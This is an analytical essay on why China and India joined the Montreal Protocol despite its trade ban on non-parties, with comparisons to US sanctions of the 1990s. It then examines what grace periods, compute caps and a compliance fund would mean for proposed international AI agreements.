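The best evidence that the fund mattered is that China and India demanded it, got it and then joined. Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the promise of financial and technical help drove China's decision to ratify, and the Chinese ministries had made such help a condition of ratifying. For India, equal treatment seems to have mattered as well as money. According to UNEP, Maneka Gandhi said in London that she was recommending the new text because the original had discriminated against developing countries and the amended one met many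 of their concerns.

India's two-year wait could fit this explanation if India was waiting until the promises were certain to become law. At London, one non-party had warned that the first fund was temporary and that final agreement on technology was not assured. The London Amendment, which contained the permanent fund and the linkage clause, could enter into force only ninety days after the twentieth party had ratified it. It entered into force on 10 August 1992, so the twentieth ratification must have come around 12 May, and India acceded about five weeks later. There is no direct evidence that India was waiting for this, and slow paperwork would also explain the delay. China joined when only two parties had ratified the amendment, so it was willing to rely on a promise that was not yet binding.

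Ansari's principle that the polluter pays made the money easier to accept. A government that takes aid in return for joining a treaty can look as if it has been bought, but compensation is money it is owed. In London several rich countries spoke of their responsibility as polluters, but the parties left this out of the treaty. Developing countries had asked for payments to be based on past CFC use, which would have made sense for compensation, but the parties chose a scale that mainly reflects ability to pay. India could therefore tell its public that the rich were paying for the damage they had done, while the United States could tell its own that it was giving limited assistance.

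Pfluger argues that payment worked only together with the threat to trade. The fund's small budget supports his argument. If India expected to spend $1.2 billion and joined when the fund had at most $240 million for everyone, something besides that money probably influenced its decision. It could have been the ban, the open-ended promise to meet all agreed costs, or India's concern for its reputation. The evidence isn't good enough to distinguish among these. If Pfluger is right, a suspicious official could have seen the fund as a sweetener for a deal his country was not free to refuse.

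Even then, he would have had trouble seeing it as containment. The donors were paying to re-equip Chinese and Indian factories, had given up control of half the committee, and had agreed to spend more if the two countries joined. When China announced its accession in Nairobi, one delegation looked forward to when the parties could "tear up" the rules on non-parties. The payments are only a modest sign of good intentions, however, since $13.3 million a year was trivial for the American government.

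The larger difficulty is that neither government is known to have alleged containment even before there was a fund. If they had later kept quiet about such a suspicion because of the money, they should have voiced it when the payments were late and the technology failed to arrive. In Copenhagen, developing countries complained about unpaid contributions, the donors' wish to restructure the fund, and the price of technology. The meeting's report does not always name the speakers, and diplomats seldom allege containment in a formal meeting. But India had not turned against the treaty, and its new environment minister, Kamal Nath, was presiding over the meeting.

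## Why CFCs were not an object of great-power rivalry

China acceded to the Protocol on 14 June 1991. Two days later the White House announced limits on selling computers and satellite technology to China, because Chinese companies had passed missile technology to other countries. India acceded on 19 June 1992, less than six weeks after the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency over rocket engines. Both governments accepted the Protocol's trade rules while they were quarrelling with Washington over other trade rules.

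The obvious explanation is that refrigerants, unlike missiles and computers, don't add to a country's power. If that is right, China and India would probably not have seen the ban as containment even without the delay and the fund, which made the treaty cheaper to join.

### What rivalry over a technology means

Two states are rivals over a technology if each values its lead over the other, and not only its own use. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. One of them, Joseph Grieco, proposed a simple formula for it in 1988:

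U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what the other side gains, k is how much the state minds the other side gaining more, and U is what the deal is worth to the state overall. Suppose a sale brings the seller 4 and the buyer 10. If k is 0, the sale is worth 4 to the seller, so it goes ahead. If k is 1, the sale is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so the seller gives up a gain of 4 to keep the buyer from gaining 10.

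The value of k depends on the goods as well as the two countries. In the 1980s the United States sold the Soviet Union millions of tons of grain while refusing to sell it advanced computers.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol refused to sell CFCs to outsiders because CFCs damaged the ozone layer, so a refusal to sell does not prove rivalry. If chemists had found a way in 1988 to make CFCs harmless to ozone, the ban would have lost its purpose and American companies would have gone on selling to China. No similar discovery would make a government willing to sell missile parts to a rival, because it fears the missiles the rival would build with them.

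### Armies, reactors and fire extinguishers

CFCs had military uses. The Indian government counted defence, atomic energy and space research among its essential uses of CFCs, and McDonald lists defence systems among the American technologies that depended on them. CFC-113 was a solvent used to clean circuit boards in military electronics. McDonald had no figures for the Soviet Union but thought Soviet use for this purpose "may be very large". American uranium enrichment plants used CFC-114 as a coolant.

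Halons mattered even more to armed forces. They put out fires in tanks, aircraft engines and ships, and they work fast enough to save a tank crew without suffocating it. A kilogram of halon-1301 does ten times as much damage to the ozone layer as a kilogram of CFC-11, yet the 1987 treaty only froze halons while it cut CFCs by half. Good substitutes for halons were scarce, which was certainly a problem for armed forces and would explain the treaty's leniency.

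The later rules were much stricter. In the University of Oslo's consolidated text of the Protocol, the limit on developed countries' halons is zero from January 1994, two years earlier than for CFCs. But recycled chemicals do not count as production, so an army could refill its extinguishers from old stocks. The American armed forces built up a reserve for this.

A product becomes an object of great-power rivalry only if a government believes that a shortage would weaken its rival in a way the rival couldn't fix. Military use alone is not enough, since armies also need paint and tyres. India made its own CFCs, mostly for refrigeration and air conditioning. If the trade ban had left its armed forces short of refrigerant, the government could have taken what it needed from refrigerator makers. A shortage of a specialised CFC such as the solvent CFC-113 would have been harder to fix, because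 a plant built to make refrigerants can't necessarily make solvents. That shortage would have inconvenienced Indian electronics factories but hardly changed the balance of power in Asia.

### Refrigerators and national power

A technology with little direct military use can still make a country powerful by making it rich. McDonald quotes an industry estimate that over $100 billion worth of equipment in the United States relied on CFCs. This figure can make CFCs seem more important to the economy than they were, because most of the value was in the equipment itself. The owner of an office building in Chicago needed a few kilograms of refrigerant to keep an expensive cooling system running, and could eventually replace both.

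The sums were small relative to India's economy, which produced about $320 billion in 1990. Even India's opening demand of $2 billion was only about 0.6% of that. The chemicals mattered a good deal to people's welfare, because India needed refrigeration to preserve food, vaccines and medicines. A government that cut off the supply to weaken India would have spoiled a lot of food and vaccines and gained almost nothing.

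CFCs also gave no lasting advantage to the countries that had them. More refrigerant helps a country cool its buildings, whereas better computers can help it design aircraft, warheads and the next generation of computers, so a small lead in computing may grow. The closest to an exception was the CFC solvent used to clean electronics, and the parties decided in 1993 not to ban goods made with it.

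### The race for substitutes

Companies did compete over what would replace CFCs. By 1989 Britain's ICI was planning a plant for HFC-134a, the main substitute in car air conditioners. Showa Denko in Japan intended to make 5,000 tons of it a year by 1993, and Asahi Glass was working on a replacement for the CFC solvent used in electronics. Elf Aquitaine, a French oil company 58% owned by the state, had bought one American CFC producer through a subsidiary and was bidding for another. McDonald advised the American government to protect the ozone layer without putting American manufacturers at a disadvantage, which is a concern with relative gains.

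The Americans did worry about the Europeans and the Japanese, but their actions suggest that this worry had limits. Just over half of the two main CFCs used in the European Community in 1987 went into spray cans, so the Community could make the whole 50% cut by giving up CFC aerosols, which had cheap alternatives. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so it had to make its cuts in refrigerators, foam and solvents, which were much harder to change. A government with a high k would have resisted a deal that cost its main competitor less. The American government instead pushed for deeper cuts than the Europeans wanted. Perhaps it expected American companies to win the market for substitutes, as the Europeans suspected.

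Some of those companies also stood to gain from the old chemicals, which an Indian official could fairly have called profiteering. Rajan quotes a 1988 notice in which the American government expected "sizeable windfalls" for CFC producers, because limits on output would raise prices. It warned that the windfalls could tempt producers to delay the substitutes.

Commercial rivalry gave producers a reason to want China and India in the treaty, because even a company that guards its patents on substitutes wants as many countries as possible to stop using CFCs. *Implementing the Montreal Protocol in China* (1999) found that China's main refrigerator makers switched to CFC-free production largely because of the world market, multinational companies and fierce competition for customers. Chinese foam producers, many of them small, switched more slowly, although the changes they needed were simpler.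 Chinese firms had trouble finding suppliers of the new technology, but the study also cites their limited money and skills and the fund's slow procedures.

### Giving up the same thing

The states that imposed the trade ban were also giving up the chemicals, whereas the governments that now restrict exports of AI chips keep buying the chips themselves. From 1996 developed countries could make new CFCs only to supply developing countries or for uses that the parties together agreed were essential, so the American army could not simply exempt itself. If the United States had wanted to keep a lead over China in CFCs, it probably would not have closed Du Pont's factories first.

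This argument is weaker for the version of the treaty that China and India rejected in 1987, which let developed countries keep half of their CFCs indefinitely. Americans used about 1.5 kg a head in 1986, so they could have gone on using about 0.75 kg, while developing countries were limited to 0.3 kg during the grace period. A suspicious Indian official could have cited this gap as evidence of containment, and India did protest that rich countries' use was unfairly high. But the Indians concluded that rich countries should pay, not that those countries wanted to keep India weak.

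### The Soviet Union joins

The Soviet Union had much more reason than China or India to distrust a trade ban designed largely by the West. Since 1949, the United States and its allies had used CoCom, a committee that coordinated their export controls, to keep advanced technology from the Soviets. In 1987, the year the Montreal Protocol was signed, American politicians were furious that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers.

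The Soviet Union signed the Protocol in December 1987 and, according to McDonald's list, became a party in November 1988, a month before Britain, France and West Germany. Ukraine and Byelorussia, two Soviet republics with their own seats at the UN, had joined separately a little earlier.

The Soviet government bargained hard for its own industry. In 1986 it released figures on its CFC production for the first time. It also proposed a global production limit divided among countries by population, with less developed countries exempt. This would have suited the Soviet Union well, because it had nearly a quarter of the developed world's people but made only 9–10% of the world's CFCs.

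The other negotiators did not accept that plan, but the treaty included a clause that helped. Under Article 2(6), a developed country could add the output of unfinished CFC plants to its 1986 baseline if it met four conditions:

- it had begun building the plants, or signed contracts for them, before 16 September 1987
- its national legislation had provided for them before 1 January 1987
- it finished them by 31 December 1990
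- its consumption stayed at or below 0.5 kg a head

The clause is generally taken to be a concession to Moscow, although it does not name the Soviet Union. It applied to chemical plants provided for in national legislation, and few market economies legislate for such plants. The deadline for finishing them was also the last day of the Soviet five-year plan for 1986–90.

The concession was probably substantial. The Soviet Union had about 280 million people, so the ceiling allowed it about 140,000 tons a year. If it made a tenth of the world's CFCs, its output was about 90,000 tons, and the clause let it grow by about half. The United States agreed to let its main military rival build more CFC plants while it was trying to stop that rival from buying machine tools.

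Soviet leaders do not seem to have thought the West was using the ozone layer against them. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 1988 that the threat to the environment was "a second front fast approaching". He thought it was becoming as urgent as the nuclear threat, and he asked for more international control.

The Cold War was ending by then, so this is an imperfect test. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range missiles in the same month that the Soviet Union signed the Protocol. But the Soviet Union had already signed the Vienna Convention in the first half of 1985, before the two men met. CoCom also survived until 1994, so better relations had not ended the rivalry over computers and machine tools. Better relations may have made Soviet leaders less suspicious in general, but CFCs still got much easier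 treatment than other goods.

### American sanctions on Chinese companies, 1991

In these years, China and India faced American trade measures unrelated to ozone, and their reactions give some idea of how each complained when it did suspect a rival's motives.

The dispute with China was about missiles. In April 1991 President Bush refused to license American components for a Chinese communications satellite because companies in the project had made missile deals. The White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) records that China had promised to be "prudent and responsible" in selling missile technology. Bush was not satisfied, and on 27 May he announced wider limits. On 16 June Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China*, reported that the president had put them into effect. They covered high-performance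 computers and technology for satellites launched on Chinese rockets, and the administration was preparing sanctions on particular companies. According to Kan (1996), in *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the United States had found that parts for the M-11, a short-range missile, had gone to Pakistan.

The State Department's *Chinese have sold the M-11 short-range missile to Pakistan* (1991) reports that China's ambassador answered questions about the M-11 on 27 June by saying that the missile China had sold to Pakistan was within the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR is a group of governments that agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and the means to make them. Although China was not a member and had never signed the rules, the ambassador defended the sale under them and did not accuse anyone of containment.

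China's angry language came two years later, in August 1993, when the United States imposed new sanctions over the same missile. China called them a "naked hegemonic act", according to a news agency report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education. Liu Huaqiu, the deputy foreign minister, summoned the American ambassador and made a protest that the Los Angeles Times' *China Threatens to End Commitment to Arms Trade Curbs* described as unusually strong. He said China had agreed to follow the missile guidelines only because the United States was lifting the sanctions of June 1991, and that it would now reconsider.

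The ambassador's restraint in June 1991 makes the Chinese case harder to interpret. Chinese diplomats were still trying to end their country's isolation. If they were being tactful that month even about sanctions that plainly concerned military power, their silence about the CFC trade ban is weak evidence that they didn't see it as a plot. China's later behaviour is better evidence. It offered its promise on missiles in exchange for sanctions relief and threatened to withdraw it when the sanctions returned. It is not known to have used its ozone commitments this way, although the fund's late payments would have given it an excuse.

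### American sanctions on India's space agency, 1992

The Indian evidence is much clearer. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic engines, and the technology to make them, from Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and can lift heavy satellites into high orbits. The MTCR restricts technology for rockets that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. It had 18 members, according to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*. Neither Russia nor India belonged to it, though Russia had promised to follow its guidelines.

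On 11 May 1992 the United States banned its companies from selling licensed goods to ISRO or Glavkosmos for two years, stopped imports from both, and shut them out of government contracts. In *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992), the State Department's deputy spokesman, Richard Boucher, says India's peaceful intentions made no difference because "there's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes." He said Washington could consider lifting the sanctions if the two sides cancelled the deal.

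The next day the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, discussed the sanctions for an hour. The record (Lok Sabha, 1992) contains all the complaints that were missing or muted in the ozone dispute. George Fernandes, an opposition member, thought America had decided that "India should not be allowed to make progress". He cited a Pentagon document whose aim, by his account, was to check India's "hegemonistic aspirations". Jaswant Singh of the opposition BJP called trade and technology the new "instrumentalities of coercion". Mukul Wasnik of the governing Congress party said that sanctions "have replaced bullets". Nirmal Kanti Chatterjee accused the Americans of trying to "strangle our development process". Several members wanted to cancel a joint naval exercise.

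Margaret Alva, the minister who replied, was more careful. She had received official confirmation only ten minutes earlier. She promised to protect India's freedom of choice and its honour, insisted that the space programme was purely peaceful, and denied that the deal broke the missile guidelines. She did not mention containment. The contrast with the ozone talks is therefore sharper among members of parliament than among ministers. When the upper house asked Maneka Gandhi about the ozone conference in August 1990, she could give a calm account of what India had gained, whereas in 1992 even a member of Alva's own party was talking about a war on Indian sovereignty.

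Officials outside parliament were blunter than Alva. U. R. Rao, the head of ISRO, dismissed the missile guidelines as arbitrary and the work of a "unilateral combination of some nations" (Sikh Heritage Education, 1992). In the Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire*, S. K. Singh, a former head of India's foreign service, asked what right the Americans had to say that "they will have missiles and nobody else will". That complaint would have made no sense about CFCs, because the Americans were giving them up.

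Some Indians thought the United States had grounds to object to the Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official at the time, later said that the deal clearly violated the MTCR guidelines and that nobody in the agency would listen to him, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). In *India should support US on rocket technology ban*, the columnist Jain accepted that an engine needing three months of preparation was useless in a missile and that money dominated Western thinking, but he still suspected there was more to the American decision.

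Money may well have played a part. Saifuddin Choudhury, a member of parliament, pointed out that an American and a French company had bid for the same contract. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face*, the Russian space official Koptev told a parliamentary hearing that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in launching spacecraft. He also expected about $600 million from staying on good terms with the Americans. This fits Grieco's formula almost exactly, since Koptev valued cancelling the sale partly for what India would lose.

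India kept trying to get the engines. In July 1992 Rao said the deal was "very much on", according to Down To Earth's *Rockets go ahead* (1992). Russia gave up the technology transfer in 1993 but sold India finished engines, and India spent the next two decades developing its own, which first flew successfully in 2014. A country that fears containment builds up its own supply, as India did with rocket engines. With CFCs, India instead took $82 million to close its factories.

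### The Super 301 threat of 1989

In May 1989, three weeks after the Helsinki ozone meeting, the United States named India, Japan and Brazil as unfair traders under the "Super 301" law. The law required the administration to identify countries with serious trade barriers, negotiate with them, and consider retaliating if they did not give way. The administration complained that India restricted foreign investment and kept foreign companies out of its insurance market.

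India refused to negotiate under the threat of retaliation. In June 1990 the Americans ruled that its practices were unfair but took no action, preferring to wait for the world trade talks then in progress. Memories of the episode lasted. Members of the Lok Sabha brought up Super 301 repeatedly in the debate of May 1992, and one said that the threat had been hanging over India like the sword of Damocles. (Some of them probably meant a related provision on patents, under which India had just lost some of its trade benefits.)

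No country's military power depended on the Indian insurance market, and the Super 301 list also included Japan, an American ally. The Indian government still reacted more stiffly to the Super 301 threat than to the ozone ban. The Montreal Protocol also threatened India's trade, but in August 1989 India sent a senior official to Nairobi to negotiate over it. The subject of the dispute can't easily explain why India reacted differently. One big difference between the threats was that the United States alone had made the Super 301 threat, under its own law, and would also judge whether India had done enough.

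### An open treaty and a closed group

The missile sanctions concerned military power, but they also came from a very different kind of arrangement, although the MTCR and the Montreal Protocol both date from 1987 and restricted trade with outsiders.

| | Montreal Protocol | MTCR |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Any state | Only states that every member accepted |
| What members gave up | Their own use of the chemicals | Some exports, while keeping their own missiles |
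| How an outsider could regain trade | Join, or comply fully | Give up the missile deal, under American law |
| Who could change the rules | All the parties, with separate majorities of developed and developing countries from 1992 | The members |
| Help for developing countries | A delay and a fund | None |

Rao's phrase about a unilateral combination of nations might also have fitted the Protocol in September 1987, when 16 of its first 24 signatories were developed countries. By 1990 it no longer did, since the parties had adopted several amendments that India proposed before it joined. India had no comparable way to change the rules of the MTCR, which it joined only in 2016.

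Offering India a way out of the sanctions was not enough to prevent a charge of containment. Boucher made the offer the day the sanctions began, but members of parliament were still furious the next morning. To accept it, India would have had to give up a technology that the United States was keeping.

The American ozone measures could also have been unilateral. In 1987, during the negotiations, members of Congress introduced bills that would have restricted trade with countries that did not join the United States in cutting CFCs. Their immediate target was the European Community. If the Montreal talks had failed and Congress had passed such a law, India might have faced much the same ban on CFCs and refrigerators, but imposed by a single government, with no one to negotiate amendments with. India would probably have reacted much as it did to Super 301.

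### Where developing countries drew the line

Developing countries had begun to make this distinction themselves. In December 1989 they passed resolution 44/215 in the UN General Assembly, against the votes of most developed countries. It called on developed countries not to use economic pressure to change the policies of developing ones. Read broadly, this could cover Article 4 of the Protocol. But several developing countries were already parties to the Protocol, and their obligation to stop importing CFCs from non-parties began ten days later.

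Mexico's behaviour best shows the distinction between trade restrictions that countries agree on together and those that one country imposes alone. Mexico was the first country to ratify the Protocol, including its trade ban. In 1991 it challenged an American embargo on Mexican tuna caught with nets that also killed dolphins. The embargo also had an environmental purpose, but the United States had imposed it alone. A GATT panel sided with Mexico.

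The tuna dispute was recent when governments met in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 12 of the declaration they adopted, countries should avoid "unilateral actions" against environmental problems outside their own territory. Measures on global problems should, as far as possible, be based on "an international consensus". The principle allows trade measures that do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. China and India accepted the declaration, and India joined the Protocol five days after the conference ended.

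Developing countries supported these texts partly for tactical reasons. A developing country likely to face American sanctions has good reason to prefer rules that need its consent, on any subject. Principle 12 is also worded so loosely that almost any country could accept it, and the United States did. Still, the texts show that developing countries could object to trade pressure in general and accept the ozone ban without obvious embarrassment.

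### How far the explanations can be separated

The ozone ban differed from the missile sanctions in both subject and form, so comparing only these two cannot tell us which difference mattered more. To find out, we need cases that resemble the ozone ban in subject or in form, but not both.

| | Open treaty | One country's law, or a closed group |
|---|---|---|
| Little to do with military power | Montreal Protocol | Super 301, the tuna embargo |
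| Directly about military power | Chemical Weapons Convention, Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Missile sanctions |

The form of a trade measure seems to explain much of the resentment it causes. Super 301 and the tuna embargo had little to do with power, but both drew strong objections to American pressure. Neither seems to have convinced the governments affected that the United States wanted to hold them down, so a measure's subject probably affects whether a complaint about coercion becomes one about containment.

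The two weapons treaties complicate this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is open to every state, but India has always refused to join because the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and would require India to give up its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for everyone and restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, much as the Protocol does with CFCs. China and India both signed it in January 1993 and had ratified it by 1997, but both objected to the Australia Group, a closed group of exporters that restricts trade in some of the same chemicals.

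So a ban on trade with outsiders can avoid being called containment even when the goods have military value, at least when the states imposing it give up the same thing and outsiders can join as equals. It probably helped that chemical weapons were no longer of much value to a state that had nuclear weapons or could build them. With so few cases, it is hard to say whether China and India would have been as accommodating about a technology that every great power expected to need.

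## What a grace period and a fund would mean for AI

The nearest AI equivalent of the Montreal Protocol would be an agreement whose members limited dangerous AI development and refused to supply outsiders with AI chips, computing power or models. No such agreement is in force. Existing trade controls are mostly one government's rules about its own exports, and a country can't get out of them by signing a treaty. But several groups have written proposals since 2023, some in enough detail to compare with the terms China and India eventually accepted for CFCs.

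### What the proposals would do to outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify by regulating its AI industry to a common standard, for example by requiring a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. In the stricter version, a country would have to write both bans into its own law, after some lead time, to be certified.

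The import ban resembles the one on goods made with CFCs, which the Protocol's parties gave up in 1993 because customs officers could not detect the solvent. AI would be at least as hard to detect in a car or a medicine. Trager and colleagues describe how auditors follow timber from the forest to the shop, but they admit that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Several details of the proposal would worry a suspicious Chinese official. According to a footnote, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying AI technology, since existing export restrictions also depend on other factors. China could therefore meet every safety standard and American companies could still be barred from selling to it. The proposal also cites the MTCR and the Australia Group, the closed groups that India and China objected to, as examples of how to control exports. It leaves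 out AI built for armed forces and intelligence services, so members would not give up the uses that rivals fear most.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) went further and drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The fullest text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American organisation expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²².

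Under this draft, outsiders could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them without special permission. They would also need authorisation for ordinary processors made in fairly modern factories, including the chips in most phones and computers. Outsiders could still rent computing power inside member countries, under monitoring, though according to the commentary members could stop this too. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them, whereas China and India faced no comparable threat over refrigerants.

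| | Montreal Protocol after 1990 | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss for outsiders | CFCs, and sales of some goods | Sales of AI goods, possibly chips and models | AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| Extra time for latecomers | Ten years for developing countries | Some lead time before enforcing the bans | None |
| Help | A fund for agreed extra costs | Inspection as a service, and shared safe AI | Possible access to AI infrastructure, but no fund |
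| Who changes the rules | Separate majorities of developed and developing countries | A board with members from leading and other AI states | The United States and China, by consensus |

The draft gives every member 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its large clusters of chips and move them into monitored facilities. It has no separate deadline for countries that join later, so a country joining in the second year would already be late. A real treaty would have to fix this. The draft does address Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

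*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a treaty with its own inspectors and cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India would be hard to persuade to accept that model, because it has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the paper also mentions as a model, would probably be easier for India to accept, since it is already a member.

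### Harm that adds up and harm that happens once

The Protocol could work with a grace period because each ton of CFCs did only a little more damage. If countries responsible for 90% of emissions stopped and the rest carried on for ten years, the ozone layer would still get most of the benefit. Scher and colleagues think AI is different because one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They write that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and compare an outsider building one to a large nuclear war.

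The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds, because risks also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of building a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one of them builds one within ten years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If an agreement stops four of them and gives the fifth a ten-year grace period, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the agreement still removes most of the risk.

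The 18% makes the delay hard to accept. Even if China's CFC use had kept growing by nearly 9% a year, ten years of it would have added roughly what the main Western and Japanese companies made in one year. Governments could measure that damage as it happened and tighten the limits, as they did in London. In the AI example, the delay causes either no catastrophe or one that nobody can repair. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so governments might have no equivalent of the Antarctic measurements to warn them in time.

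The allowance would also get more dangerous over time, whereas a kilogram of CFC did the same harm in 2005 as in 1989. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take under 2 × 10²¹. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish that training in little more than a day, and the draft lets anyone own sixteen H100s without monitoring.

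A trend like this can't be relied on for ten years, and the draft restricts research on better training methods to try to stop it. But a country with a grace period for research could keep finding those methods and publish them for everyone else. Delaying the research restrictions would therefore be worse than delaying the limits on the number of chips.

All this depends on taking superintelligence seriously. A government that thinks the main dangers of AI are fraud and cyberattacks sees harms that grow with use, as ozone damage grew with emissions, and a delay could be reasonable for those harms. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A government that isn't worried enough would see the refusal of a grace period as harsh and would probably look for another motive.

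### China as a leading developer

China also has a weaker claim to a delay than it had in 1987, when it used far less CFC per head than the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

That figure is less informative than it looks. It draws on data from Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a set of tests, so it can't include models that companies keep to themselves. It also doesn't show how many chips each country has or how many people each could serve. A company can often catch up by copying what has already worked for a rival, so one that is six months behind wouldn't necessarily take the lead in the seventh month. The estimate is also almost a year old, which is a long time in this field.

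The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already trained a model, V3, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times what the draft would allow. If the limit did not apply to China for ten years, Chinese companies could keep training models of this size and much larger ones. The United States would be unlikely to accept the limit for itself on those terms.

An Article 5 test based on population would make the problem worse. Suppose developing countries could each have one H100 per million people without restriction. A country of five million would have five chips and would need over six years to reach 10²⁴ operations. China would have about 1,400 and would need about eight days. A per-head allowance made sense for CFCs, because people use refrigerators and the harm depends on how many refrigerators there are. But the danger of a training run depends on its total size, so a per-head allowance would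 let the countries that could do the most damage have the most chips.

Joining could also make it easier for China to buy American AI chips. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval. The United States and China would both be members, so this could end most American restrictions on selling chips to Chinese companies. That offer would be hard to mistake for containment, and it would probably reassure Beijing more than a grace period of any length.

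The offer does not include the machines that make chips. Selling those would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so Washington could keep refusing. The draft also restricts research on designing and manufacturing better AI chips, so China would find it difficult to build its own supply. Scher and colleagues have a safety reason for this, since a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. But a Chinese official would notice that the rule also preserved an American advantage.

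### A delay for smaller duties, and India

A poor country could reasonably ask for more time to meet the duties in the draft that are not about catastrophe, such as finding and moving its chips, training inspectors and passing new laws.

The commentary considers doing this in stages. Countries might have ten days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, another thirty for those with more than 10,000, and longer for the rest. But stages give a government more chances to hide chips. A hundred H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about four months, so even a small cluster would matter if it stayed hidden for a year. It would be safer to require a country to declare every cluster at once but let it wait before moving the small ones.

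Trager and colleagues would give governments help instead of extra time. The organisation they propose could inspect companies directly for any government that lacked a capable regulator. This would spare a small country the cost of building an agency, though some governments would dislike having foreigners inspect their companies.

Many everyday uses need no grace period, because the draft doesn't restrict them. Members could keep running existing models, and could get exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Developing countries needed extra time under the Protocol because it controlled the CFCs in ordinary refrigerators. An AI agreement could avoid most of that problem by controlling only the largest training runs.

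India's position is closer to the one it had over CFCs. It is a large country that is well behind the leaders and wants room to grow. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would probably stop fewer projects in India today than in the United States or China. But India isn't as harmless as its 7,000 tons of CFCs made it look in 1989. Its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme in March 2024, and planned to make at least 10,000 AI processors available. If these were all H100s working together, they could pass the limit in a little over a day. (In practice, several companies supply them from separate sites.)

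India would have a good argument that the treatment of existing models is unfair. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Their owners could keep using them, but India could not train a new one. India made much the same complaint about the 1987 treaty. The complaint is a little weaker here because developers have published many of those models for anyone to run. India could also adapt them to its own languages with up to 10²³ operations.

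Inspections would be a more serious obstacle. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site, so an Indian company would need China's permission to train a medium-sized model. India and China still dispute their border, and it's hard to imagine any Indian government agreeing to this.

In 1990 India cared about who made the rules as well as how much time it had to comply, and it got a system of separate majorities. Under the AI draft, India could only recommend amendments, and the Executive Council would not have to adopt them. For India, a seat on the Council would probably be worth more than a grace period.

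### What the money would buy

The Multilateral Fund worked partly because the cost of compliance could be calculated. A foam factory needed certain equipment, the equipment had a price, and afterwards the factory made much the same foam. A fund for AI could pay for at least three things, but none is as simple as replacing factory equipment.

The fund could compensate countries for models they agreed not to train, but nobody knows what those models would have been worth. Suppose India claimed $50 billion for giving up a 10% chance of creating a $500 billion industry. If the donors thought the chance was 0.1%, they would offer $500 million. Both sides could be sincere, and no auditor could determine whose estimate was closer. The ozone fund did not cover slower growth, even though slower growth in refrigeration was much easier to estimate.

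Paying countries not to build something also gives them a reason to start building it. This problem was mild for the ozone fund, which paid China and India to close factories, because a country needed a CFC factory before it could be paid to close one. But a country might be able to claim money from an AI fund just by announcing an ambitious project.

**Computing capacity.** The second possibility is to pay for chips, data and training in countries that are short of them. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN secretary-general recommended something similar, a global fund for AI. The fund would help to provide models, computing power and training programmes, according to the Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024). The UN's *Objective 5.9* records that governments then asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing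 options". His report is dated 2 July 2025 (UN, 2025).

Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists some of these options, including bonds that would raise money early against later pledges, and debt relief for countries that promised to spend the savings on AI skills and infrastructure. Digital asset exchanges might also contribute, and the fund might release grants only when projects met agreed targets.

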